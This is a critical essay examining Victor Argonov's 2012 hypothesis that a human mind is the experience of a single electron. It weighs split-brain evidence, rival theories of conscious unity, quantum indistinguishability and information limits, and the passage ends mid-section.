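# Victor Argonov's hypothesis that a single electron could be conscious

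## What problem was Argonov's paper meant to solve?

Under the single-particle hypothesis, every electron is conscious, and what people call a human mind is the mind of one electron in the brain. Victor Argonov, a physicist at the Pacific Oceanological Institute in Vladivostok, proposed it in June 2012 in a ten-page article, *Neural Correlate of Consciousness in a Single Electron*. In Argonov's usage, a neural correlate of consciousness is a physical system in the body that holds complete, objectively detectable information about a creature's experience. Consciousness here means subjective experience: sensations, emotions, mental images and acts of will. It does not include intelligence and memory, which Argonov attributes mostly to ordinary nerve tissue.

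The article appeared in *NeuroQuantology*, in a section headed "Opinion and Perspectives". Norway's register of scientific journals has graded the journal as non-scientific since 2008, and the Scopus database dropped it in 2022 over "publication concerns". The argument could still be good, but readers can't rely on the journal's peer review and have to check the steps themselves.

Argonov wanted to explain why a person is one observer rather than many. Several physicists and neuroscientists had already proposed that consciousness depends on a large-scale quantum state in the brain, and part of the appeal was that such a state might explain this unity. Argonov thinks they chose the wrong physical object to explain it.

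### One observer

Argonov uses "spatial unity" to mean that one observer has the sensations of many sense organs at once. Someone eating soup by an open window, for example, tastes the soup, hears the street and feels the draught. Temporal unity means that the same observer is still there a moment later, and next week. Temporal unity is a much more demanding idea because it makes the observer indivisible, and Argonov writes that "it is hard to imagine 1.5 or 2.3 observers."

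A brain does not fit this description, because a surgeon can cut it and its physical state keeps changing. In the seventeenth century, Descartes argued that the observer is not physical, because every physical thing has parts and the observer has none. Argonov agrees that the observer has no parts but rejects the claim that every physical thing has parts, since physicists have found none in some particles, including electrons and quarks. Most of the paper follows from this change, which leaves few candidates for an observer that must be both physical and indivisible.

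### Split brains and joined twins

Two medical cases show that the question is worth asking. In the better known one, surgeons treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 250 million fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. The left half controls the right hand and, in most people, speech, while the right half controls the left hand. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga discovered the odd effects of the surgery in the 1960s. Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, gives the example of a patient who holds a comb in the left hand with eyes closed and cannot say what it is, but will run it through their hair.

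Argonov describes such patients as seeming to have two independent minds, and lists three readings. Thomas Nagel, in this summary, held that the surgery literally splits one consciousness into two. Roland Puccetti held that every brain houses two all along. Charles Marks held that there is only one, even afterwards. The account of Nagel looks wrong. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, count Nagel among the philosophers for whom the patient has no whole number of observers, perhaps one and a half, which is the very thing Argonov finds hard to imagine. (Argonov also cites the same Nagel article among works that treat unity as a possible illusion, and that is nearer the mark.)

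That description is now disputed. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported in *Split brain* that patients with a complete cut could detect something anywhere in their visual field, and could report where and what it was well above chance, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud. They concluded that the operation divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers. Pinto then joined eleven other researchers, including critics of that conclusion, for the 2020 review by De Haan and colleagues. The reviewers agreed that most patients cannot compare shapes across the midline but can detect and locate things on both sides, though they disagreed about the reason. The two halves still have connections lower in the brain, each half has some control over the arm on its own side, and one half may signal the other through tiny movements of the eyes or face, which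 researchers call cross-cueing. The reviewers judged the evidence insufficient to decide whether there is one conscious agent or two.

More recent patients have again shown the textbook result. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three people with complete cuts. When the experimenters touched a finger on one of patient TJ's hands, she could indicate the spot with that same hand 26 times out of 26, but she could show the matching spot on the other hand only 4 times out of 30. With an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing. Surprisingly, a fourth patient, BT, whose surgeon had stopped about a centimetre short of a full cut, passed every test some six years later, including 10 out of 10 on touch between the hands. BT's brain scans looked normal too, Fernandez reports. Some of the tests ran to only three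 or four trials, and one patient with a complete cut copied block patterns equally well with either hand, which doesn't fit the pattern. Still, a near-total cut with no visible effect and a total cut with a drastic one look more like a threshold than a gradual change. That suits the view that observers come only in whole numbers, though the experimenters were measuring behaviour and synchrony and had no way of counting observers.

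The two camps met in March 2026 at the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's symposium *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026). Michael Miller, one of the team behind the new tests, had given some of these patients a version of Pinto's task with eye tracking, and found no sign of unified control. Edward de Haan stood by the earlier data, but the wording has softened from the 2017 abstract, which said the operation "does not create" two perceivers, to the 2026 one, which said it "does not necessarily create" two agents. So Argonov's "two independent minds" is still accurate as a description of the behavior of many of these patients under test, as is the remark that nobody has a clear explanation. Even Puccetti's reading has a recent parallel in *Hemispheric disparity theory*, a 2026 proposal that the unity of the ordinary mind is only apparent, with two consciousnesses overlaid.

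The other case is Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head. A strand of tissue connects their thalami, the parts of the brain that relay sensory signals. Argonov, relying on a 2011 newspaper article, writes that each girl receives what the other's eyes and ears take in but moves only her own limbs and behaves in her own way. If shared sensory data were enough to make one observer, the Hogans should be one observer, but by all accounts they are two.

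The evidence from the Hogan twins, Krista and Tatiana, is much thinner than the evidence from split brains, and a good deal of it is family anecdote. The Week's *A bond like no other* describes Krista taking a drink while Tatiana, looking elsewhere, puts a hand below her breastbone and says "Whoa!" Maclean's *conjoined twins share each others senses* describes Krista happily eating a pickle while Tatiana nearly gags, which would mean that they share the taste but react to it differently. In film from 2017, each twin, with her eyes covered, correctly says where somebody is touching the other. Mind Hacks' *best of both worlds* (2010) asks why nobody had formally tested the sharing, given how often children's special abilities vanish under testing. In *A case of shared consciousness* (2020), the philosopher Tom Cochrane argues from where in the brain the processing happens that the twins most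 likely do share experiences, but he concedes that practical experiments cannot show this directly. One detail of Argonov's account may also be wrong, because 1cademy's *Shared Sensory Experiences in the Hogan Twins* mentions some shared control of movement, though this is a weak source, a study note based on an introductory psychology textbook.

### Some quantum vocabulary

Argonov's proposal and one of its main rivals both use a few terms from physics. The wave function describes a quantum system's state mathematically, and physicists use it to calculate the probability of each measurement result. A superposition is a weighted sum of several states. For example, an electron can be in a sum of "here" and "there", although a measurement finds it in only one of them. Entanglement is a link between systems in which the whole has a complete state of its own but the individual parts do not. In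 a collective quantum state, many particles behave in some respects as one. The usual example is a Bose-Einstein condensate, typically an extremely cold gas whose atoms are all in the same state.

Entanglement and collective states appeal to people worried about the unity of the mind because they are the nearest thing in physics to many objects being one object. But they are hard to find in a brain, because decoherence, the loss of observable superposition effects when a system interacts with its surroundings, tends to be very fast in anything warm and wet.

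### Three rival explanations

In the standard twentieth-century explanation, which doesn't involve quantum states, consciousness is unified because the brain works as a whole, either by pooling information or by its neurons firing in step. Francis Crick linked conscious activity to rhythms of about 40 cycles a second. On this view, if a network split into two groups, each with its own rhythm, there would be two consciousnesses. Argonov replies that synchrony is a matter of degree and never perfect. He also argues that what counts as an "indivisible" information system depends on somebody's definition, whereas the existence of an observer surely does not.

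Integrated information theory offers an answer to part of that. Its supporters assign each system a number for how strongly its parts act on one another as a whole, and identify the conscious subject with the system where the number peaks. Christof Koch applied this to split brains at the Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium. He argued that as a surgeon cuts through the corpus callosum, severing a few more fibres eventually lowers the value for the whole cortex below the value for one hemisphere, and at that moment one mind becomes two. Koch thinks BT has not reached that point. This boundary is sharp, so the complaint about degrees doesn't apply. The complaint about definitions is harder to answer, since people chose how to calculate the number, and Koch's account leaves open which of the two resulting minds, if either, is the one that existed before surgery.

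The second rival is the quantum theory of Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist. It concerns microtubules, hollow protein tubes inside neurons that serve as the cell's scaffolding and transport rails. On their view, the microtubules enter a collective quantum state that spreads between neighbouring neurons through small channels called gap junctions, until a whole network forms one "hyperneuron". They hold that experience comes with the "objective reduction" of such states, a collapse that happens without any measurement. OMCAN, a group with a site at the University of Oxford, describes the theory in musical terms in *Neuroscience needs a revolution*, with the microtubules orchestrating the collapses across many frequencies. Argonov objects that physicists doubt such states could last in living cells (Max Tegmark's estimates of decoherence are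 the best-known reason), and that Penrose's rule for collapse is controversial and hard to test.

As of 2025 and 2026, the theory has more laboratory work behind it than it had in 2012, but its central claim is still unproven. Wiest (2025), a supporter, relies heavily on evidence from anaesthesia in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*. In a 2024 experiment from Wiest's own laboratory, rats given a microtubule-binding drug took significantly longer to fall unconscious under the anaesthetic isoflurane, an effect of nearly two standard deviations. This is decent evidence that isoflurane works partly through microtubules, but not that microtubules hold a quantum state, let alone a conscious one, because a drug that alters a neuron's scaffolding could change its response to an anaesthetic by ordinary chemistry. Wiest considers one ordinary route, through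 the transport of materials to the synapses, and thinks existing data count against it. But Wiest also grants that mice without working GABA receptors, which respond to the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, are somewhat resistant to isoflurane too, and most of the field attributes anaesthesia to a mixture of targets. Other experiments bear more directly on the quantum claim. One group measured superradiance, a cooperative emission of light, in microtubules at room temperature, but this is far from showing a state that spans many neurons and constitutes somebody's experience. Another group interpreted brain-scanner signals from conscious volunteers as signs of entanglement, and a critic has challenged that interpretation.

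In the third rival view, the conscious thing is a single cell. In 1890 William James discussed the "pontifical cell", a neuron that receives a person's whole sensory input and is itself the subject. Later versions, from Erhard Bieberich, Jonathan Edwards and Steven Sevush among others, allow many such cells in one brain, all having nearly the same experience. On whether one neuron can take in that much, Argonov cites Bieberich's figures of up to 50,000 synapses (input contacts) on a large neuron of the prefrontal cortex and an input of several megabytes a second. If every synapse delivered a yes-or-no signal every two milliseconds, the neuron would receive about 3 megabytes a second. This is an upper limit, because most cortical neurons fire far less often. To explain how many cells could get the same picture, Bieberich suggested that neurons organise themselves into fractal networks, in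 which the parts repeat the pattern of the whole.

Argonov objects that more than a century of research has found no place in the brain where everything comes together. Many pontifical cells would explain the failure, but the case for them is speculative. Edwards and Somov (2023) use the same fact to support such a case in *The Case for Conscious Experience Being in Individual Neurons*. They argue that experience does come together, so if there is no single place where it happens, there must be many, and that only the dendrites, or input branches, of individual neurons bring signals together. They give a typical neuron about 10,000 inputs, considerably fewer than Bieberich's largest, and think that thousands or millions of cells in one head each have the sense of being "me". They also argue, as Argonov does not, that entanglement is a poor basis for rich experience, which needs many independent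 signals, because entangled signals are correlated and so carry less information.

### Which part would be me?

Those objections each apply to only one theory. The paper's main objection applies to all three and concerns temporal unity. Anything with parts can be divided, although Argonov exempts hadrons, particles such as the proton, because their quarks cannot be pulled out singly. If a synchronised network of neurons is a person, and a surgeon divides it into two working networks, a synchrony theorist can say that there are now two consciousnesses but cannot say which of them contains the original self.

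In the Penrose-Hameroff theory, the question of whether a person survives arises even without surgery. Hameroff accepts that many gap junctions close in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, and the collective state then breaks up. Argonov reports Hameroff's answer that the self stays alive because "microtubules are still the same", but cites a 2011 work that is missing from the reference list, so the context is hard to check. Argonov replies that without synchrony the microtubules do not make up any single thing. A further objection, which Argonov does not raise, is that if having the same microtubules is enough for a person to survive the night, the collective state was never what made that person last. Hameroff could accept this and use the quantum state to explain only spatial unity, but then the lasting self would depend on protein structures that cells keep repairing and rebuilding.

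A single neuron does better because it does not normally split, but future technology might break one and mend it, which would raise the question again. A defender of any of these theories could answer that every division kills the person. Argonov finds that too strange, since people would then die whenever the structure of their network changed, and he regards it as close to giving up on a lasting self.

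All this has force only for someone who thinks that "which one is me?" must have an answer, as Argonov openly does. Under the heading "Disclaimer", Argonov postulates unity "in a strong Cartesian-like form", in space and in time, and admits that some readers will find this too strong. Argonov links the opposite view, that unity (at least over time) is a kind of illusion, with Daniel Dennett among others, calls it rather popular, and sets it aside for want of room. This is a large omission because anyone who agrees with Dennett will see no need for the task at which the three rivals failed. Argonov also presents the idea as a hypothesis, not a proof, and hopes that research on how information moves inside cells will confirm or refute it. A reader who grants the assumption needs to find something physical that cannot be divided. Argonov proposes an electron, a "pontifical particle" that takes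 over the role of James's cell.

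## What does the paper claim, and does it explain a single lasting self?

Argonov never numbers the steps that lead to the pontifical particle, but they come to this:

1. A person really is one observer, at each moment and over time.
2. The observer is something physical.
3. Any physical thing with parts can come apart, and then nothing settles which piece is the original observer.
4. Elementary particles, electrons among them, have no parts.
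5. So the observer is an elementary particle.

The rival quantum theories fail at step 3. A Bose-Einstein condensate may behave like one huge particle, but it consists of many particles and can break up. Argonov therefore treats any collective quantum state in the brain as a group of separately conscious particles in similar states, with no additional consciousness for the group.

Dennett and others would reject the postulate in step 1. Step 3 doesn't single out elementary particles by indivisibility alone, because Argonov exempts hadrons such as the proton, which then qualify as well as electrons do. The real reason for choosing electrons is chemical, since they respond to the molecules around them. A bigger gap is that the five steps don't show that an electron lasts over time. It can't be divided, but it could still vanish or change places with an identical one.

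### Many observers in one head

On this view, every electron is conscious, and perhaps every fermion, the family of particles that also includes quarks. An electron observes its own energy, its momentum and the "shape" of its wave function, and feels them as sensation and will. Most electrons experience very little. Chemically active electrons in living cells have richer experiences because their far more complicated surroundings give them more complicated states. A few of those in an animal's brain are pontifical particles, meaning that sensory data act on them directly and they act directly on behaviour.

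In Argonov's hypothesis, ordinary networks of neurons store memories and do most of the thinking. A pontifical particle only perceives and takes part in the last stage of a decision.

One brain may also hold many conscious electrons, synchronised so that they all feel the same things and make the same choices. A person eating soup could be a thousand observers, each tasting the soup and convinced of being the only one there. Argonov gives no number, but he openly drops the principle of one consciousness per human. This is an odd conclusion for an argument that starts from the unity of the mind, because it makes each observer a single mind but not the human being.

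The hypothesis makes split-brain cases easy to describe. Argonov agrees with Puccetti that every brain contains many persons, whom outsiders cannot tell apart until something desynchronises them. The Hogan twins would be two groups of particles with overlapping input. But this explanation fits any result. Argonov could say that the surgery desynchronised the electrons if a patient behaves like two agents, or that a remaining pathway kept them synchronised if the patient behaves like one. The hypothesis also gives no reason why the surgery should produce two groups of observers rather than two hundred, except that the brain has two hemispheres, and every other theory can use that fact too.

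Argonov calls the underlying philosophy neutral monism, the view that there is only one kind of substance. In his version, all of it is physical, so scientists can study consciousness by objective methods, and all of it is conscious, so nobody has to explain how consciousness first appears in a complicated system. Larger objects are systems of independently conscious particles. Information is a tool for describing matter and has no special status.

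Philosophers more often use "neutral monism" for the view that the basic stuff of the world is neither mental nor physical. By that usage, Argonov's position is closer to panpsychism, the view that fundamental physical things have experiences. The label matters less here because Argonov (2014), in *Experimental Methods for Unraveling the Mind–Body Problem*, counts both views as materialism. By materialism he means only that every feature of experience has an objectively detectable counterpart in matter.

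### Chisholm's particle

Argonov names some forerunners, including Leibniz, the Russian rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and the physicists David Bohm and Basil Hiley, but he omits the closest one, the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Thirty-four years earlier, in *Is There A Mind-Body Problem?* (1978), Chisholm proposed that a person may be literally identical with a microscopic particle, presumably somewhere in the brain.

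Chisholm reached a similar conclusion without quantum physics. A human body consists of different matter on different days, so what is true of the body today is true because of the matter that makes it up today. But when a person is sad, Chisholm argued, nothing else feels the sadness for them. He concluded that a person must be something that has exactly the same parts for as long as it exists. If that thing is physical, the most likely candidate is a small, intact piece of the body.

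An obvious objection is that particles are too simple to think, and that thinking requires a brain. Chisholm replied that the particle does have a brain, the one it sits in. He held that the brain is the organ of consciousness but not the thing that is conscious, just as the nose is the organ of smell but isn't what does the smelling. He also accepted that a person would then weigh less than a milligram. The 175 pounds on the scales would be a property the person borrows from the body, much as a driver who says "I'm out of petrol" borrows one from the car. This fits Argonov's hypothesis, in which neural tissue does the processing and the electron has the experience.

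Thomas Donahue, in *The Person as a Brain Microparticle*, concluded that Chisholm's argument gives the thesis no support. One fault is that it assumes a person must be either a physical thing or an immaterial mind, which ignores Peter Strawson's view that persons are a basic kind of thing with both mental and physical properties. The point about sadness also fails, because someone who thinks that a person is a series of stages can say that today's stage feels sad and is part of the person, not a substitute for them.

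Donahue then built a better argument from a puzzle made famous by Derek Parfit. Surgeons divide a person's brain and put each half into a new body, and both patients wake up with the original person's character and apparent memories. What happened to the original person? It seems wrong to say that they died, since people have survived with half a brain. It seems arbitrary to say that they became one patient rather than the other, since the two are exactly alike. And the two patients can hardly be one person, since they live separate lives. Parfit inferred that the question may have no definite answer. If the self is a single particle, the question does have a definite answer, because the original person is whichever patient received that particle.

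For Donahue, this creates "some presumption" in favour of the thesis, meaning that it is more reasonable to accept it than to deny it. That is a modest claim, and it depends on answering any remaining scientific objections. Donahue admitted to not knowing whether neurons contain anything that stays intact for a lifetime. The weak point is Donahue's judgment that it is harder to believe that some questions about survival have no answer than to believe that a person is a speck in the brain. Plenty of people would say the reverse.

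An electron is a good candidate for the intact part that Donahue couldn't identify. Argonov also has an advantage over Chisholm in the puzzle case, because his many conscious electrons can easily supply an observer for the other patient. But on Argonov's hypothesis, a brain may contain many pontifical particles from the start, and some would go left and others right. Each observer would have a definite fate, but the question of where the original person went would again have no single answer, because there was no single original person.

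### Chalmers's quark

Putting the mind in one particle is attractive mainly because nothing has to be combined. Panpsychists usually have to explain how the tiny experiences of many particles add up to one human experience, and William James gave the classic reason to doubt that they can. If twelve men each have one word of a sentence, none of them is conscious of the whole sentence, and standing them close together doesn't create a consciousness that is. The philosopher David Chalmers classifies the possible replies in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, including the view that human experiences are the experiences of some fundamental physical entity. In the version he calls the "dominant monad view", after Leibniz, that entity could be a single quark in the brain.

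Chalmers is discussing a type of view here and does not mention Argonov. His article grew out of a talk in July 2012, a month after Argonov's article appeared. But the objections also apply to Argonov's hypothesis, and Argonov's text allows some answer to each.

A self that depended on a single quark might not survive the quark's disappearance. This is less of a problem for an electron. No one has observed an electron decay, and the measured lower limit on its lifetime is above 10²⁸ years. An electron can annihilate with a positron, its antiparticle, but brains contain very few positrons.

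How could one particle play the rich causal role that experience seems to play? Argonov would say the role is smaller than it looks, because neural networks do most of the processing and a pontifical particle helps trigger the impulses of certain neurons. Whether one electron could help trigger a neuron's impulses is a question about biophysics.

Chalmers regards two further objections as harder to answer, at least if experience is the inner nature of physical properties such as mass and charge. First, one quark is physically like any other, so if one has a human mind, there should be a vast number of identical subjects throughout the universe. Second, a quark's physical structure seems far too simple to match the complexity of human experience. Argonov answers both objections by proposing that experience depends on the particle's state and not just on its kind. All electrons have the same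 mass and charge, but their wave functions can differ enormously and can be very complex. This is a decent reply to the general worry, provided that each electron has its own wave function.

Chalmers advises putting the one-particle view aside unless it comes with serious revisions to physics. He thinks identifying the subject with a whole entangled system deserves a closer look, although stable entanglement across a brain seems unlikely. Argonov reaches the opposite verdict. More recently, the philosopher Siddharth has defended a version of the general idea in *Leibniz provides the blueprint for panpsychism*, which describes a world of conscious subjects that neither fuse nor split.

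### Is it the same electron?

Temporal unity requires that the electron having someone's experiences tonight is the one that had them this morning. Physics makes that hard even to state. Suppose there are two electrons and two available states, A and B. You would expect to be able to say that electron 1 is in A and electron 2 is in B. Quantum mechanics does not allow this description. The permitted state is

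ψ = [A(1)B(2) − B(1)A(2)] / √2

which contains both assignments with equal weight and opposite sign. If you swap the labels 1 and 2, ψ becomes −ψ. Probabilities depend on the square of its size, so no measurement can detect the swap. The minus sign has real consequences: if A and B are the same state, ψ is zero, which is why two electrons can never share a state and why atoms have the structure they do. On the usual reading, then, the theory does not describe two electrons whose identities happen to be hard to track. There is an electron in A and an electron in B, and no further fact about which is which.

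This also weakens the reply to Chalmers about resemblance. In the formula, electrons 1 and 2, each taken on its own, are both half in A and half in B. The same rule applies to all electrons, so if an electron's experience depended on the state assigned to its label, the electrons in a brain would feel exactly what the electrons in the Moon feel.

Physicists avoid this absurdity by naming electrons after their places. "The electron in this trap" identifies an electron if no other electron's wave function overlaps with it. But the location Argonov favours is a carboxyl group, a cluster of one carbon and two oxygen atoms found in proteins. It holds about two dozen electrons, many of them in overlapping states and some of them shared between atoms. "The electron in this orbital" there refers to a position that any electron could fill. Argonov could say that the observer is whatever fills the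 position, but then the lasting self would be a feature of a molecule's structure. An enzyme can break a molecule apart, so the electron would lose its advantage over microtubules.

Entanglement adds to the difficulty because, as Chalmers notes, following William Seager, entangled particles can be said to merge. The entangled pair is then the basic thing, and the two original particles are at most aspects of it. One mechanism Argonov suggests for giving many pontifical particles the same sensory data is a large entangled ensemble of ion channels, the protein pores through which charged atoms cross a neuron's membrane. The more strongly this mechanism ties the particles together, the harder it is to regard them as separate observers with their own states.

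Bohm's version of quantum mechanics gives "the same electron" a clear meaning, because every particle has a definite position at all times and follows a continuous path. Argonov wrote in 2014 that a 2011 attempt to measure such paths for photons gave "at least an aesthetical argument" for deterministic interpretations of this kind. But the 2012 paper places human experience in the wave function, which in Bohm's theory belongs to all the particles together. The experience would therefore not belong to the individual electron that the path identifies.

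### Kant's elastic balls

Even if physics allows one electron to stay the same electron for eighty years, it does not follow that one electron has a person's experiences for all that time. Kant gave an analogy in a footnote to the first edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). An elastic ball that strikes an identical one head-on passes on all of its motion. Kant imagined substances that pass on their thoughts in the same way, along with the awareness of having had them. The last substance would remember all the earlier states as its own, although they had occurred in other substances. So a feeling of having always been the same self is no evidence of a lasting substance.

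Argonov's hypothesis makes such a replacement especially easy, because the memories are in ordinary neural tissue and the electrons wouldn't have to pass anything on. A new electron would receive the same memories and sensory input as its predecessor, and would immediately believe it was the person who went to school and got married.

The pontifical particle might be replaced often. Cells continually break down and rebuild their ion channels, typically over days or weeks, and the electrons go with the old material. If pontifical particles are in ion channels, a person would have hundreds or thousands of successive observers over an ordinary lifetime, none of whom would notice the change. A defender could look for a molecule that neurons keep for life, most obviously DNA, but ion channels were attractive because they help the neuron fire.

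The same gap arises every night during sleep. Argonov had asked Hameroff what preserves the self when the brain's collective state breaks up under anaesthesia. Argonov's own answer is that if synchrony breaks, the particles' selves survive but their consciousness becomes primitive. Even so, nothing in the paper ensures that the same electron resumes the same role in the morning. The hypothesis provides lasting observers, which its rivals could not promise, but it does not explain why each person has a single observer for life.

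### Immortality without memory

Argonov argues that if a self belongs to an electron, "souls" are physical and immortal. On this view, the self survives the body's death, though it loses its memory and its consciousness becomes primitive. If an animal then eats the electron, there is a small chance that the animal's brain will come to use it, which would be a kind of reincarnation. People might one day use nanotechnology to do this deliberately.

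A human brain contains roughly 5 × 10²⁶ electrons. Even if a billion of them were pontifical particles, an electron that reached a random place in a brain would have only about one chance in 5 × 10¹⁷ of being one of them.

Argonov also expects the hypothesis to remove a doubt about cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Low temperatures do not destroy electrons, so a revived patient could be the original person. Engineers might also move a pontifical particle into another body, a project Argonov calls "settleretics". Argonov says such technologies are ethically dubious without a solution to the problem of unity, because nobody could prove whether the original person had survived.

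Electrons survive cremation as well as freezing, so if the self lasts as long as its electron does, freezing the body preserves the self no better than burning it. Freezing might preserve the arrangement of the brain, with its memories and character, which is valuable on almost any theory of the mind. Under the hypothesis, engineers trying to revive the person would also have to put the right electron back in the right place, and nobody could check whether they had, because no measurement distinguishes it from the others.

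Donahue gives a reason to think that survival without memory matters to people. Suppose you learn that somebody is about to suffer terrible pain. This person will have neither your body nor your memories and character, but will be the same subject of experience as you. Donahue expects you would be terrified and do everything you could to stop it. That seems right, and it suggests that people care about being the subject even when their body, memories and character are gone.

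The paper offers a kind of immortality that someone might reasonably dread, if their electron could one day end up in an animal in pain, but it seems to offer little to hope for. People who hope to survive death mostly want to see their families again, finish what they were doing, or at least know that they are still around. An electron in the soil can do none of this. If the electron's survival after death makes a person's life longer, then so do the billions of years it existed before they were born, and hardly anyone counts those years as part of their life.

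Philosophers and physicists have written almost nothing about these claims, and nobody appears to have published a reply to Argonov, for or against. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* (Sattin, Magnani and colleagues, 2021), a review of 68 articles published between 2007 and 2017, summarised the paper without criticising it. Quantum theories were the largest group in the review, with twelve articles. In 2014 Argonov listed single-electron consciousness alongside neural synchrony, collective quantum effects and single-cell consciousness as attempts to explain the unity of consciousness, and wrote that all of them "remain controversial".

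## Could one electron hold a human experience and act on the brain?

A few whole numbers describe an electron's state in an atom. To show that an electron could still contain a human experience, Argonov estimates how much information it can hold.

### Forty bits or a trillion

The estimate starts from the uncertainty relation between energy and time. If a state lasts for a time Δt, its energy has a definite value only to within about ΔE, where

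ΔE × Δt ≈ ħ/2 ≈ 0.5 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds

and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For Δt Argonov takes 0.025 seconds, roughly the shortest moment people can tell apart and one cycle of Crick's 40-a-second rhythm. That gives an energy resolution of 2 × 10⁻³³ joules, or 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ electronvolts (eV). The paper appears to print 2.25 × 10⁻¹⁴ eV, a slip that doesn't affect the conclusion. At room temperature an electron's energy typically fluctuates by about 0.025 eV, so there is room for about 10¹² distinguishable energies.

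Forty bits, or five bytes, are enough to pick out one possibility from a trillion. Argonov thinks this might encode an act of will but not perception. A comparison that isn't in the paper supports this view. A neuron taking in 4 megabytes a second receives about 800,000 bits in 0.025 seconds, or 20,000 times as much. Extra states with the same energy hardly help, since even 10³⁰ states can encode only about 100 bits.

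Argonov calls this Alternative 1. It assumes that the electron experiences only what an experimenter could measure. In Alternative 2, the electron experiences its whole wave function, which is a sum

a|A⟩ + b|B⟩ + c|C⟩ + …

Here A, B and C are possible results of measuring the electron's state, and the probability of each is the squared magnitude of its amplitude (a, b or c). With 10¹² terms, the electron would hold at least 10¹² bits, over a million times the neuron's input. Argonov suggests that each state might correspond to a quality of experience, such as redness or sourness, and each amplitude to the strength of that quality.

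Argonov concludes that only Alternative 2 is realistic, and that the wave function must therefore be physically real and not just a tool for calculation. But this follows only for someone who already accepts that an electron has a human's experience. Anyone else could conclude from the same 40 bits that the observer isn't an electron.

### Information that nobody can read

The capacity in Alternative 2 follows a general rule. According to Caves and Fuchs in *Quantum information*, specifying the state of a system with D levels takes m(D − 1) bits if you give each amplitude to m bits of accuracy. At ten bits each, Argonov's electron, with its trillion levels, would hold 10¹³ bits. But m can be as large as you like, so you could use 800,000 bits to describe the direction of an electron's spin, which has only two levels. By this count, any electron has room for a human experience, and Argonov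 doesn't need the trillion levels. The count is so high because it treats two states as different even when they behave almost identically in every possible experiment.

Far less information can be extracted. In 1973 Alexander Holevo proved that nobody can extract more than log₂D bits from a system with D levels. For 10¹² levels that is about 40 bits, the same as in Alternative 1, so no instrument could read any of the extra information. *Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory* calls the information needed to specify a state "specification information" and the information that can be extracted "accessible information". Caves and Fuchs illustrate the gap with a sender who encodes ten bits by pointing a particle's spin in one of 1,024 directions. The receiver gets less than one bit, because no measurement can reliably tell overlapping states apart.

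Forty bits are plenty for controlling behaviour. At Caves and Fuchs's figure of 2.14 bits per character of English, someone speaking 15 characters a second conveys less than one bit every 0.025 seconds. But Argonov wants experience to be completely detectable, and under Alternative 2 almost none of the information is. He replies that this limits what we can know, not what exists, much as nobody can see the whole of a large object without turning it round. But turning an object round doesn't change it, whereas measuring an electron changes its state, so the next measurement no longer examines the original state.

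*Quantum information theoretic approach to the hard problem of consciousness* (Georgiev, 2025) treats the same limit as an advantage and identifies experience with the unobservable quantum state. On this view, other people can learn some facts about your experience, up to Holevo's limit, but you can't convey what it is like, because that part doesn't convert into ordinary bits. This would explain why experience is private, and Argonov could adopt the explanation if he gave up complete detectability. But the explanation works only if the identification is right, and all matter has an unobservable quantum state too.

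Georgiev also attributes elementary experiences to all particles, but does not place a human mind in a single particle. In *Quantum information theoretic approach to the mind–brain problem*, Georgiev counts something as a single mind only if its state cannot be separated into independent parts. Under this rule, the human mind is an entangled state of proteins in the membranes of millions of neurons, and a particle entangled with others has no mind of its own. The rule also has the strange implication that clusters of water molecules form minds lasting a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and Georgiev needs an extra physical process to stop the whole universe from becoming one mind.

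Matching states to qualities of experience raises another problem, because the list of amplitudes depends on which states you choose to write it in. For a spin,

|up⟩ = (|left⟩ + |right⟩) / √2

so the same electron is purely "up" in one description and an equal mixture of "left" and "right" in another. If "up" is redness, "left" is sourness and "right" is warmth, is the electron seeing red, or tasting something sour and feeling warm? Nothing in the state decides. Argonov could say that the energy states are the special ones. Another option is to let the surroundings choose, since decoherence does pick out a preferred set of states. But it does so by destroying superpositions of them, and those superpositions are what gave Alternative 2 its capacity.

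### An electron in a protein

The figure of a trillion energies also requires that an electron can have any energy in the thermal range, but bound electrons have separate energy levels. Argonov points out that neighbouring atoms, electric fields and the electron's spin split these levels into sublevels, but this produces far fewer than a trillion. In a carboxyl group, Argonov's favoured location, raising an electron to the next level takes ultraviolet light of about 6 eV, more than 200 times the thermal energy, so at body temperature the group's electrons are practically always in their lowest state. The surrounding protein and water do have an almost continuous range of energies, because their atoms constantly vibrate and collide, but Argonov's scheme treats them as observers separate from the electron.

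To show that one electron's wave function can be very complex, Argonov reproduces a picture of the word "OPTICS" written on an atom, crediting a 1999 numerical experiment by Bromage and Stroud. Their article concerned wave packets, in which an atom's outer electron stays bunched together as it moves. Physicists have made simpler packets in the laboratory. *Creating Rydberg electron wave packets using terahertz pulses* (Bromage, 2017) describes using them to confine an electron in all three dimensions while it orbited along a line. *Quantum States Made to Order* (Physical Review Focus, 1998) shows a packet that Weinacht, Ahn and Bucksbaum built from levels 25 to 32. They also measured its amplitudes, which doesn't break Holevo's limit because physicists measure a wave function by preparing the same state many times.

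The known examples of elaborate single-electron wave functions come from isolated Rydberg atoms, whose outer electron is very far from the nucleus. The University of Stuttgart's *Sculpting Rydberg electron orbitals* (2026) describes a theoretical proposal to shape these wave functions with focused lasers, and gives their width as up to a few micrometres. They couldn't survive in tissue. By the textbook formulas for hydrogen, an electron in level 30 is about 50 nanometres from the nucleus, and 0.015 eV is enough to remove it. A neuron's membrane is about 8 nanometres thick and the thermal energy is 0.025 eV, so such an atom would overlap thousands of molecules and quickly lose its electron.

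### How long does the state last?

An electron's energy can be definite to within 10⁻¹⁴ eV only if its state stays coherent for the full 0.025 seconds. Even if a moment of human experience lasts that long, the electron's coherence may not.

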